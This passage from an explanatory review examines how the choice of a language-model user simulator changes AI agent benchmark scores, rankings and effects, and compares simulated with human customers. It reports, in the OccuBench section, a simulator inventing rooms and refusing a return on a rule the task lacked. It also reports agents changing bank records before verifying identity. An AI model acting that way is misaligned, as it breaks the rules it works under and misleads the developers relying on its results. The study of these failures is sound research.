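| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 74.3% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 68.6% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 66.2% | 33.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.9% | 61.8% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6% | 65.2% | 29.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1% | 52.4% | 23.0% |
| GLM-5 | 62.6% | 64.1% | 23.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9% | 54.7% | 25.4% |

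The Gemini and Qwen environments agree on which agent is better in 24 of the 28 pairs formed by the eight agents, a Kendall's τ of 0.71. Hu and colleagues say that the four disagreements involve mid-ranked agents with small gaps between them. That is true of two of the pairs. In the other two, with the Gemini environment, Qwen 3.5 Plus was 7.3 points ahead of GLM-5, and Kimi K2.5 was 10.2 points ahead of MiniMax M2.7, the lowest-ranked agent. The gap between Kimi and MiniMax is almost three standard errors, so most developers would have concluded that Kimi was better, but with the Qwen environment MiniMax was 2.3 points ahead.

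Switching the simulator from Gemini to Qwen lowered the completion rate by 4.5 points on average, but the effect varied by agent, as the γ terms in the formula above allow. Kimi lost 11.7 points while GLM-5 gained 1.5, which changed the gap between them by about 13 points. Some of that change is noise, since each rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The Qwen agent lost 8.1 points when a copy of itself simulated the environment, so it evidently did not benefit from being paired with its own model.

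When GPT-5.2 simulated the environment, it often made correct solutions impossible. In a triage task, the agent had to discharge a patient and move another into the vacated room, but GPT-5.2 invented two other empty rooms. The agent reasonably used one of them and failed. In another task, GPT-5.2 left the only suitable database specialist off a staff list. In a third, it refused a product return because the 30-day window had expired, although the task didn't include that check. GPT-5.2 was the best agent in all three environments, so being a good agent doesn't make a model a good simulator.

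All this lowered the average completion rate from 67.9% to 29.3%, but the ranking changed much less. The order was the same in the GPT-5.2 and Gemini environments for 21 of the 28 pairs, with six reversals and one tie. A fairly stable ranking therefore doesn't guarantee that the simulator is working properly. The comparison also favours Gemini, because Hu and colleagues used it to build the tasks and removed those that were unsolvable with it.

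### Does a design change still help?

Developers also use simulators to decide whether a feature is worth adding. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do better with a human partner who can answer questions, correct drafts and approve risky actions, using a language model to play the partner. With GPT-4.1 in that role, adding the partner raised the task completion rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points across five agents and six domains.

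GPT-4.1 was also the judge and one of the agents. As an agent, it gained the most, at 16.9 points, while Claude Sonnet 4 gained about 9, DeepSeek-V3 between 2 and 3, and the small Llama-3.1-8B nothing. GPT-4.1 may be good at using advice, or it may work unusually well with a copy of itself. Wu and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini as partners on a subset of the tasks, which helps separate these explanations. The claim that a partner helps requires only that the gain stay positive with each of them, but the 8.4-point figure applies to GPT-4.1 as the partner.

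Lim and colleagues found a case where the benefit itself disappeared. They studied skill files, short documents added to an agent's prompt that explain how to carry out a procedure. One measure was the share of tasks in which the agent changed a bank's records before verifying the customer's identity. In an earlier version of the study, an agent based on Qwen3.5-Flash did this in 32.0% of tasks, and skill files seemed to reduce that share.

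With a stronger simulator, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the same agent broke the rule in only 10.4% of tasks without skill files and 11.5% with them. The fall from 32.0% to 10.4% is too large to be noise. Since the agent was the same, the original rate must have depended heavily on how the simulated customer behaved. One plausible reason is that some simulators give their identity details sooner, which would leave the agent less opportunity to act without them.

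Lim and colleagues then reran every condition that had used a different simulator, so that all 30 combinations of model, agent design and document access had the same simulated customer. Skill files still helped in some combinations. They reduced violations from 41.7% to 15.6% for an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 that received the relevant documents in advance, and from 14.6% to 3.1% for the Qwen agent when it had to search for the documents itself. The researchers conclude that skill files improve compliance only in agents that often break the rule. Whether the Qwen agent seemed to be one of these agents depended on the simulator.

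Skill files also made the details of the agents' database changes more accurate in all ten combinations of model and document access. Lim and colleagues say that this benefit doesn't depend on the simulator, but these ten results alone can't establish that, because all of them used DeepSeek-v4-Pro as the customer.

### Which results were stable?

Success rates were the least stable. A developer who required 70% success on τ-bench retail would have approved the GPT-4o agent with Kimi-K2-Thinking or Sonnet 4.5 as the simulator, but rejected it with GPT-4o or Sonnet 3.7. Violation rates also change with the simulator, so anyone who reports that "the agent breaks this rule in 10% of conversations" needs to name the simulator.

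Rankings were more stable when the agents differed widely in performance. GPT-5.2 came first in all three OccuBench environments, even the one that made many tasks impossible. Rankings of agents with similar scores were unreliable, and the reversal of Kimi and MiniMax shows that even a ten-point lead may reverse when the simulator changes. The direct evidence comes from simulated workplaces, and there is little comparable evidence for simulated customers.

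Only some effects kept their direction when the simulator changed. In GAUGE, the judge's approval was associated with success for both simulated customers, but much more weakly when GPT-5.4 played the customer. The apparent benefit of skill files for the Qwen agent vanished with a new customer, with whom the agent broke the rule only about a third as often. An effect probably depends most on the simulator when it comes from correcting a mistake that only some simulated customers provoke.

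## What does agreement across simulators rule out, and what can it not rule out?

If the same agent comes out ahead with several simulators, its lead probably doesn't come from behaviour unique to one of them. The lead may still come from behaviour that all the simulators share but people don't. Adding simulators doesn't rule this out, because each new one may behave the same way.

### Where a simulated success rate comes from

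The formula in the last section split an agent's success rate into its average over simulators, the difficulty of the simulator and the effect of the particular pairing. People don't appear in that formula. The model below, which is this reference's own, divides the agent's average into its success with people and two kinds of shared bias. For agent *a* and simulator *s*, the measured success rate is

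y(a, s) = H(a) + b + c(a) + d(s) + e(a, s) + noise

| Term | Meaning | When the simulator changes |
|---|---|---|
| H(a) | Success rate when people play the same customers, using the same reward | Stays the same |
| b | Shared bias that affects all agents equally | Stays the same |
| c(a) | Shared bias particular to agent *a* | Stays the same |
| d(s) | How much easier or harder this simulator is than the others, for all agents | Changes |
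| e(a, s) | How much better or worse agent *a* does with this simulator in particular | Changes |

By convention, c averages zero over the agents, d averages zero over the simulators, and e averages zero over the agents and over the simulators. A mistake in the answer key doesn't count as bias here, because H(a) depends on the same key.

A developer who runs several agents with several simulators, often enough to average out the noise, can calculate d and e (β and γ in the earlier formula). But H, b and c appear only as a sum. An agent that averages 74% across simulators might succeed with 74% of people, or with 60% if the shared biases add 14 points. More simulated conversations can't show which is true, because every simulator in the set would give the same results either way.

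Comparing two agents with the same simulator removes part of the problem:

y(A, s) − y(B, s) = [H(A) − H(B)] + [c(A) − c(B)] + [e(A, s) − e(B, s)] + noise

The simulator's difficulty d cancels, as β did in the last section, and so does b. If simulated customers are easier than people by the same amount for every agent, the developer can still choose the right agent. The difference in c remains, and it is the same whichever simulator she uses.

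Disagreement is therefore more conclusive than agreement. If two simulators rank A and B in opposite orders, by more than noise can explain, at least one of the rankings is wrong for human users. If the simulators agree, both may be right or both may be wrong.

Which errors count as shared depends on what the developer varies. Suppose three models play the customer using the standard τ²-bench prompt, which tells them to hold back details until asked. Any effect of that prompt on an agent's score then goes into b or c. If the developer adds a second prompt that tells the customer to volunteer everything at once, part of that effect moves into d and e, where she can see it.

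### Three simulators that prefer the wrong agent

Suppose a shop is choosing between two agents. Agent A asks for everything it needs in one long message, and agent B asks one question at a time. All three simulators answer every question in a long message. People tend to answer the first one or two and ignore the rest, so agent A often has to guess. The invented success rates are:

| | People | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 | Simulator 3 | Average of simulators |
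|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 70% | 72% | 80% | 74% |
| Agent B | 65% | 61% | 69% | 71% | 67% |
| A's lead | −5 | +9 | +3 | +9 | +7 |

The simulators add 14 points to A and 2 to B. The average of the two is b = 8, so c(A) = 6 and c(B) = −6. Simulator 1 is 5 points harder than average and simulator 3 is 5 points easier. The pairings account for the rest. For example, simulator 2 lowers A's score by 2 points and raises B's by 2, so A's lead is smallest with that simulator.

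The shop has only the simulated columns. It would see that the success rates vary by up to ten points and would be right not to trust any one of them. But A wins with all three simulators, by seven points on average, so the shop would probably choose A. With people, B is five points better. A's average margin over B is therefore 12 points higher in simulation than with people, and this difference is c(A) − c(B).

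The shop would have seen the same six simulated numbers if agent A succeeded with 66% of people and agent B with 59%, and the simulators overstated each rate by 8 points. Choosing A would then have been correct. The shop can't tell which situation it is in until it has some results with people.

### Why a tenth simulator adds almost nothing

Averaging over simulators reduces the errors that differ between them. To see by how much, call a simulator's error the difference between A's lead with that simulator and A's lead with people. Let each error have variance σ², and let the errors of any two simulators have correlation ρ. (This ρ is a correlation between errors, not Spearman's ρ.) The variance of the average error of k simulators adds up k variances and k(k − 1) covariances:

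Variance = [kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] / k² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

The first part, σ²ρ, comes from the shared bias and doesn't shrink as k grows. The second part comes from the pairings and the noise, and averaging divides it by k. Independent simulators would have a variance of σ²/k, so k correlated simulators are worth

k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies this formula to panels of judge models and credits it to Kish, who published it in 1965. However many simulators the developer uses, k_eff can't exceed 1/ρ.

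| Error correlation ρ | 2 simulators | 3 simulators | 5 simulators | 10 simulators | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.77 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The last row uses 0.77, the average correlation that Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured between the errors of three language models that forecast world events. If simulators' errors were that correlated, three simulators would count as about 1.2 independent ones. Suppose the error in a single simulator's estimate of A's lead has a standard deviation of 6 points. Averaging three independent simulators would reduce this to 3.5 points, but averaging three with a correlation of 0.77 would reduce it only to 5.5, and averaging a thousand would reduce it only to 5.3.

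The developer won't notice this from the results. She would normally judge the precision of an average by how much the simulators differ, so the average looks more precise when they are more alike. But those differences don't include the error the simulators share. In the same example, she would calculate a standard error of about 1.7 points when the real error is typically 5.5.

She also can't estimate ρ from simulated conversations alone. A simulator's error is the difference between its results and results with people, so measuring whether two simulators err together requires results with people on at least some comparisons.

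### How much should three matching verdicts persuade?

A developer who only wants to know which of two agents, A or B, is better can calculate the odds from the simulators' verdicts. Suppose she initially considers the two agents equally likely to be better, and each simulator independently picks the better agent 80% of the time. A verdict for A is then four times as likely if A is better (0.8) as if B is better (0.2). If three simulators all pick A, the odds that A is better are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability above 98%.

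Now suppose there is a 30% chance that a shared artefact decides all three verdicts at once. Perhaps all the simulators like long messages. The artefact favours the better agent half the time and the worse one the other half. In the remaining 70% of cases, the simulators are independent as before. The probability of three verdicts for A is then

if A is better: 0.7 × 0.8³ + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.508

if B is better: 0.7 × 0.2³ + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.156

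The odds are now only about 3.3 to 1, a probability of 77%. With one simulator, they would have been about 2.4 to 1, or 71%, so the second and third simulators together add about six percentage points.

As more simulators agree, the odds that A is better fall from 3.4 to 1 with two simulators to 2.5 to 1 with five and 1.5 to 1 with ten. Ten independent simulators that are each right 80% of the time would all pick the better agent only 11% of the time, whereas an artefact makes them agree every time. When all ten agree, the artefact is therefore the more likely explanation. This result depends on the 80% accuracy. If one agent is so much better that a simulator without the artefact would almost never get it wrong, unanimity isn't suspicious.

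Reducing the chance of an artefact helps much more than adding simulators. If the developer cut that chance from 30% to 5%, three matching verdicts would give odds of about 16 to 1.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

The 30% was invented, and the right figure for simulated users is unknown. But language models do make the same mistakes in other kinds of work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used published answers from two leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions they had both answered wrongly. On a leaderboard from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. On Stanford's HELM, with 71 models, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

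More accurate models had more errors in common. In a regression on the HELM data, raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation increased their agreement on errors by about 13.5 percentage points. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. Two brands may also be selling the same model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

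Random guessing is a low baseline, though, because some wrong options tempt people too. A user simulator should make the mistakes people make, such as confusing two order numbers as often as real customers do. The harmful errors are the ones that models share with each other but not with people, and agreement on wrong answers doesn't distinguish these from errors that people also make.

Spiro found a similar problem in forecasting. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 settled questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. He measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The average was 0.77, and it hardly changed when he left out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three behave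 like "a single oracle with noise", and cites earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

But this measure also counts luck as shared error. If two perfect forecasters both put 70% on an event and it doesn't happen, both are off by 0.7, and over many such questions their errors would have a correlation of 1. So part of the 0.77 comes from the questions being hard to predict. A better sign of shared bias is that all three models gave "yes" too high a probability, by 7, 12 and 14 points on average. The average of their forecasts would still be about 11 points too high.

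When models share errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

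The vote was less accurate than the best model, but that doesn't by itself prove that the models share errors, because some of them were weak. Average accuracy across the voting models was about 75%, so the vote improved on a typical member. Still, 15 independent voters with that accuracy would have a correct majority about 98% of the time. The vote fell 14 points short of that, partly because some questions are hard for every model.

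### Panels of judges

Studies of judge models are closer to the simulator problem, because researchers use panels of judges for the same reason developers use several simulators. Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, counting the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if they had voted independently. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Little of the shortfall was explained by some items being harder for all the judges.

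*SynthAVE* (2026) applies the same formula to a panel of judges that check labels for online shopping, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applies it to judges that choose the better of two answers.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 judge configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
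| Five small open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three frontier judges in the last row were each right 91% to 93% of the time on the main dataset, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. Using frontier judges from different companies didn't make their errors less correlated. The average error correlation was 0.42 across companies, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. In *SynthAVE*, however, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

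Mixing strong and weak judges made the largest difference. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open one was only 0.07, and adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone. Adding judges with independent errors helps only if they don't make too many. Similarly, a weak simulator added for variety may forget its request halfway through the conversation.

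The effective number also doesn't show how errors are distributed across the simulators. Hossain and colleagues point out that if a small group of judges shares a blind spot, the average correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable. With three simulators, two that share a bias can outvote the third.

A developer who runs 115 tasks with three simulators has 345 conversations, but not 345 independent observations, since a task that is easy with one simulator is usually easy with the others. Hossain and colleagues examined the same error with judges' votes. They repeatedly drew sets of 100 answer pairs and tested whether the judges preferred one side. In 28% of the sets for one category of question, the result was significant only because the test treated every vote as a separate observation. For mathematics, this happened in at most 2% of the sets. Treating each task as one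 observation corrects this error, but does not remove a bias that the simulators share on every task.

None of these studies measures user simulation. A judge or forecaster has a right answer to find, whereas a simulated customer only has to behave as people would, so the correlation between simulators' errors could be lower than 0.4 or higher than 0.77. Spiro suggests that models might err alike because of overlapping training data and similar helpfulness training. Helpfulness training could plausibly affect simulated customers even more. Zhou and colleagues did find that simulated customers were more cooperative than people.

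### An old argument about models that agree

Biologists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether agreement among imperfect models is evidence. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) argued that every manageable model of nature contains false simplifications. He proposed studying the same question with several models that simplify in different ways but share one biological assumption. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that if the models all lead to the same result, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

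One of his examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. He derived it from two quite different models, then noticed that both left out genetics and assumed that populations move towards an optimum. To remove a shared assumption, he built a third model with one gene in two variants, and the result still held.

Levins also gave an example in which agreement was misleading. According to a standard equation for population growth, a species that reproduces faster has a smaller average population. A model of many predators and prey gives the same answer. But the two models had a shared bias. In both, a faster growth rate also makes an overcrowded population crash faster. This unintended effect produces the result, and adding a simple term for outside predators to the growth equation can reverse the result.

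Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea to measurement, experiment and theory, and explained that it is attractive because m independent lines of support, each failing with probability p, all fail together with probability p^m. Three independent simulators that are each wrong 20% of the time would all be wrong only 0.8% of the time. But Wimsatt requires the lines of support to be at least partly independent, and warns of "illusory robustness" when researchers wrongly assume independence. With the 30% artefact from the earlier example, the chance that all three simulators are wrong rises from 0.8% to 15.6%.

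Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, question whether agreement among models is evidence that their shared result is true. As Weisberg (2005) explains their argument in *Robustness Analysis*, a theorist may know that at least one of the models is true, know that all are false, or not know either way. If one is true, anything that all the models imply must also be true. Orzack and Sober argue that agreement is not evidence in the other two cases. Simulated users seem to fall into the case where all the models are known to be false, because no language model behaves exactly like a person.

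Levins replied that he had never meant agreement to replace observation. Biologists use observation to choose the assumption the models share, and later to test what follows from it. Weisberg accepts that Orzack and Sober's argument holds for arbitrary sets of models, but thinks it leaves out what scientists learn from particular sets.

Weisberg's example is the Volterra principle, that a pesticide which kills both predators and prey increases the number of prey relative to predators. In the simplest model, the ratio of predators to prey is rb/m, where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators and b is how efficiently predators turn food into offspring. The pesticide lowers r and raises m, so the ratio falls. Weisberg then adds a limit on the number of prey, and then a limit on how much a predator can eat. The populations no longer cycle endlessly as they did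 in the first model, but the pesticide still favors the prey.

In Weisberg's account, the models support a conditional claim. If prey growth mostly controls the number of predators, and predator deaths mostly control the number of prey, then a general pesticide will favour the prey, other things being equal. To apply the claim to a particular lake, a biologist still has to find out whether its fish meet the condition. Weisberg doesn't regard the analysis as confirmation in itself, but he thinks the theorems it produces are likely to be true.

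The invented shop is an example of this. The three simulators correctly showed that agent A does better if customers answer every question in a long message, but the shop wrongly assumed that its customers answer them all.

Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, examined the same problem for climate models, which also share simplifications. Orzack and Sober's favourable case requires a true model, but Parker considered a weaker condition, that at least one model in the set is likely to be good enough to answer the question correctly. A simulator could meet this condition without behaving much like a person, as long as it ranks the two agents correctly. Even so, Parker concluded that agreement among the climate models of the time neither showed that a prediction was likely to be true nor justified much more confidence in it.

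### When agreement is still evidence

Orzack and Sober are right that agreement among false models guarantees nothing, but a developer rarely needs a guarantee. In the example with the 30% artefact, three matching verdicts still raised even odds to 3.3 to 1. This works only if the simulators match human results on which agent is better more often than chance, and the developer can't learn whether they do from the simulators alone. The natural evidence would be a record of past comparisons with people on similar tasks and agents.

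The simulators also have to differ in a way that could change the result. Suppose the shop suspects that agent A wins only because simulated customers answer every question at once. A fourth ordinary simulator would prefer A whether or not the suspicion was correct, so it wouldn't help. But the shop could instruct a simulator to answer only the first question in each message. If A is really better with people, this simulator might still prefer A 80% of the time. If A's lead comes from the complete answers, it might do so only 20% of the time. A verdict for A would then cut the odds that the suspicion is correct to a quarter of what they were, and a verdict for B would quadruple them. Levins did much the same when he added genes to his third model.

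Such a test is useful only if the behaviour it introduces is realistic. A simulated customer who ignored all questions would also make A fail, but would be no closer to a real customer. The shop therefore needs some evidence of how people respond to long messages, perhaps from old chat logs, before it writes the instruction. It also has to suspect that long messages matter. If agent A's advantage came from some other behaviour the simulators share, the fourth simulator would probably share it too, and a result favouring A would look like confirmation.

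## Do simulators share errors that separate them all from people?

Simulated customers share some errors. They are more polite than people, and with most of them the agent earns the reward more often than with people. Other errors go in opposite directions. One simulator sounds unsure too often and another almost never does, so comparing those two would at least reveal a problem. Zhou and colleagues provide the broadest evidence, having compared 31 simulators with people on the same tasks.

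### Replacing the simulator with 451 people

The researchers recruited 451 adults in the United States, aged 18 to 80, through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of these, 89% spoke English as their main language. A participant read a τ-bench instruction in a side panel, chatted with the agent as the customer it described, typed a stop command when the task seemed finished, and then filled in a survey. Three separate groups of participants each covered all 165 retail and airline tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2, and the usual program computed the reward.

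Any two groups of people will differ somewhat, and comparing three groups shows by how much. A simulator is therefore unrealistic only if it differs from people by more than the groups differ from one another.

The 31 simulators were 27 general-purpose models and four specialised ones, which their developers had trained to imitate users or sound human. Each ran the tasks three times. Zhou and colleagues then counted words and patterns in the customers' messages and grouped the counts into four dimensions.

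| Dimension | Some of the things counted |
|---|---|
| D1, communication style | Words per message, messages of three words or fewer, polite words, dashes |
| D2, information | Share of the customer's words in the first two messages, order numbers and email addresses per message |
| D3, clarification | Words such as "maybe" or "definitely", questions, pushback such as "are you sure?" |
| D4, reaction to errors | Signs of frustration, accusing words such as "useless", changes of plan marked by words such as "instead" |

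For each count, M is the simulator's value and H is the human value, and the score is

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which scores about 7 out of 100 (100 × 2 × 1.0 / (29.0 + 1.0)). GPT-4o sounded unsure in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%, which scores 67. A simulator that sounded unsure half as often as people would also score 67. A low score therefore shows that a simulator is unlike people, but two simulators with the same low score may have opposite faults.

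The User-Sim Index averages the four dimensions with two other measures:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − calibration error) + ratings] / 6

The calibration error is the average gap in success across five groups of tasks, from hardest to easiest. For the ratings, a model and the participant answer the same survey about the same conversation, and the score is 100 minus their average disagreement, measured as a percentage of the scale.

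| | One group of people against another | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Best simulator on this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 60.8 (Qwen3-235B) |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 88.9 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 83.1 (GPT-5-mini) |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 (GPT-5.1) |
| Success rates (100 minus calibration error) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
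| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 78.3 (Claude 3 Haiku) |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 76.0 (DeepSeek-V3.1) |

DeepSeek-V3.1, the best simulator overall, scored almost 17 points below the human figure. Communication style accounts for 42% of that shortfall and ratings for another 23%. Style includes features such as dashes, which probably make little difference to whether an agent can process a refund. On the measure relevant to developers who want to know whether a simulator gives the right success rate, the best simulator matched people as well as people matched each other.

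The human figure for ratings also looks too high. A score of 97.4 means that answers differ by an average of 2.6% of the scale, but the questions have only three to five possible answers, so neighbouring answers are at least 25% apart. To reach that score, different people who each held their own conversation with the agent would have to choose the same answer about nine times in ten. More likely, the human figure comes from comparing averages, in which individual disagreements cancel out, while the simulators' scores come from comparing answers task by task. If so, the true gap in ratings is smaller than the one in the table.

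More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, only GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini swapped places in the ranking, and their scores had been nearly equal in the first test. But the human conversations were still with GPT-5.2, so the second test doesn't show how people would behave with another agent.

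### Two customers return an air purifier

In one retail task, a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. The return took eight turns with a human participant. The agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number, and the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The lookup failed, so the participant tried the customer's user ID with the postcode. When the agent later asked which order it was, the participant answered, "I am not sure".

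With GPT-4o as the customer, it took three. The simulated customer greeted the agent and gave the same name and postcode in a complete sentence, adding that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. The agent found the order immediately. The customer then confirmed the item, the order number and a refund through PayPal in a single message, and thanked the agent.

Zhou and colleagues use this pair to show that simulators give polished, complete information early, while people reveal it in fragments. The styles do differ, but both customers gave the same name and postcode when the agent asked, and neither knew the order number. The agent's lookup failed in one conversation and worked in the other, so the human conversation may have been longer partly because of the agent.

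In a second pair of exchanges, the agent opened the wrong airline reservation. The participant soon stopped explaining and just repeated "Wrong reservation", whereas the simulated customer apologised for not knowing the right number and asked the agent to help find it. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate differences, so the examples don't show how common such exchanges are.

### Some errors are common to simulators and others aren't

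Simulators were more polite than people in every comparison. GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages, and people did in 15.3% of theirs. On a subset of 50 tasks, the figures were 44% for GPT-5-mini and 11% for people. Seshadri and colleagues, who also ran τ-bench tasks with human customers, found polite words in 39.2% of GPT-4o's messages and 19.9% of people's.

The contrast was even larger outside customer service. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users. In each, the user asked an assistant to help plan a trip, a meal, a gift or a course of study. A judge model classified the user's tone as polite in 99.8% of the simulated conversations and 4.7% of the human ones. Simulated users gave positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations, compared with 25.1% for people, and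 promised to follow the advice in 95.6%, compared with 13.6% for people. People usually gave no feedback.

These participants described their own habits and preferences before starting, and they could exchange a task that seemed unrealistic. Playing an invented customer therefore can't be the only reason people are less polite than simulators. However, all the simulated users were GPT models. The judge was too, although its labels matched manual checks at least 89% of the time. The two sets of users also had different tasks and partly different assistants.

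Simulators write longer messages than people in some studies, but not all. In the planning conversations, their messages averaged 178 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 37 for people. In the τ-bench conversations of Seshadri and colleagues, GPT-4o averaged 13.4 words per message, and people averaged between 11.2 and 13.7, depending on their country and dialect. Message length apparently depends on the prompt and the task. Wang and colleagues also found that simulators and people both usually asked for a broad plan first and then refined parts of it. The judge rated the assistant's advice as highly useful in almost all conversations with either group.

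Other errors go in opposite directions in different simulators. GPT-4o sounded unsure twice as often as people, but UserLM-8B, a specialised simulator, sounded unsure in only 3.0% of messages. It sounded very certain in 10.6%, while people did in 1.0%. GPT-4o signalled a change of plan in 19.1% of messages and people in 8.4%, which Zhou and colleagues describe as a typical difference. Yet on the 50-task subset, GPT-5-mini signalled a change of plan less often than people (8% against 12%).

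The change-of-plan count is also a poor measure of how customers react to mistakes. It includes all messages, not only those that follow an agent's error, and a customer who asks for a red suitcase "instead" may just be stating the task. The politeness result is more reliable because a list of polite words measures politeness fairly directly, and three separate teams found the same difference.

### How much easier are simulated customers?

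The agent had a success rate of 63.6% with people and a higher rate, up to 77.8%, with most of the general-purpose simulators. The simulators with higher rates used models from several companies, so switching from one to another would usually have left the agent's score too high.

Most general-purpose simulators overstated the agent's success by less than the 14 points between those two figures. A simulator's calibration error is the average absolute gap across difficulty groups, so the overall gap can't be larger. That error was below 0.14 for 21 of the 27 general-purpose models, with a median of 0.123, so a typical model overstated the agent's success by at most about 12 points.

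Some of the calibration error is also noise. If tasks were spread evenly over the five difficulty groups, chance alone would give a perfect simulator with three runs an error of about 0.06 against one group of people. Two groups of people would differ by about 0.08, very close to the 0.081 that Zhou and colleagues measured. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored 0.081, so its success rates were nearly as accurate as this test could show.

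The agent succeeded less often with each of the four specialised simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions. These are small models, and UserLM-8B sometimes began by announcing that it was a customer service agent. It also gave nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details per message as people, which should have helped the agent. The low scores are thus probably due to broken conversations rather than to more realistic, harder customers. A developer who averaged these simulators with the general-purpose ones might get close to the 63.6% success rate with people, but only because two unrelated errors cancelled.

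Zhou and colleagues think general-purpose simulators are an "easy mode" because they give information early, cooperate after mistakes and rarely show frustration. This is plausible, but their index doesn't predict which simulators are too easy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 28th of 31 on the index but had the lowest calibration error, while GPT-5.1 ranked fourth and had one of the highest, at 0.172.

Some of the gap may instead come from participants who misread the instruction or forgot part of it. The judge model, GPT-5, screened the human conversations and should have removed those cases. To check this screening, one researcher labelled 51 conversations by hand. GPT-5 accepted 36 of them, including two that the researcher considered bad. If the same share of all accepted conversations were bad, and the agent failed in every bad one, its measured success rate with human users would be about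 4 points too low.

The filter could also have made people look more like simulators than they are. It rejected six of the 40 conversations that the researcher considered good. If GPT-5 tended to reject curt or confused customers, it removed some of the people who are hardest for an agent to serve.

### Language models give kinder ratings

When GPT-5.1 answered the survey about the human conversations, it rated the agent higher than the participants had. Its average was 1.11 points higher on a three-point question about whether the agent felt human-like, which is more than half the range, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point question about willingness to use the agent again. Its overall score was higher by 18% of the range. Zhou and colleagues report similar patterns in the other models. However, GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than participants in judging whether the agent had completed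 the task.

Participants had also gone through the conversation themselves. Their screen showed the agent's intermediate steps, and some complained that these steps made the replies seem long, which could explain part of the difference in how human the agent felt.

The planning conversations show a similar gap, but lenient scoring by the models explains only part of it. Wang and colleagues asked users to rate the advice from 0 to 2 for detail and practicality. Simulated users gave almost perfect marks on both, while people averaged 1.65 and 1.57. When human annotators rated the simulated conversations, they gave 1.87 and 1.82, so more than half of the gap remained. People who only read a plan may be easier to satisfy than people who might have to carry it out, and the plans also differed.

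### Eighteen tasks, two dialects and four countries

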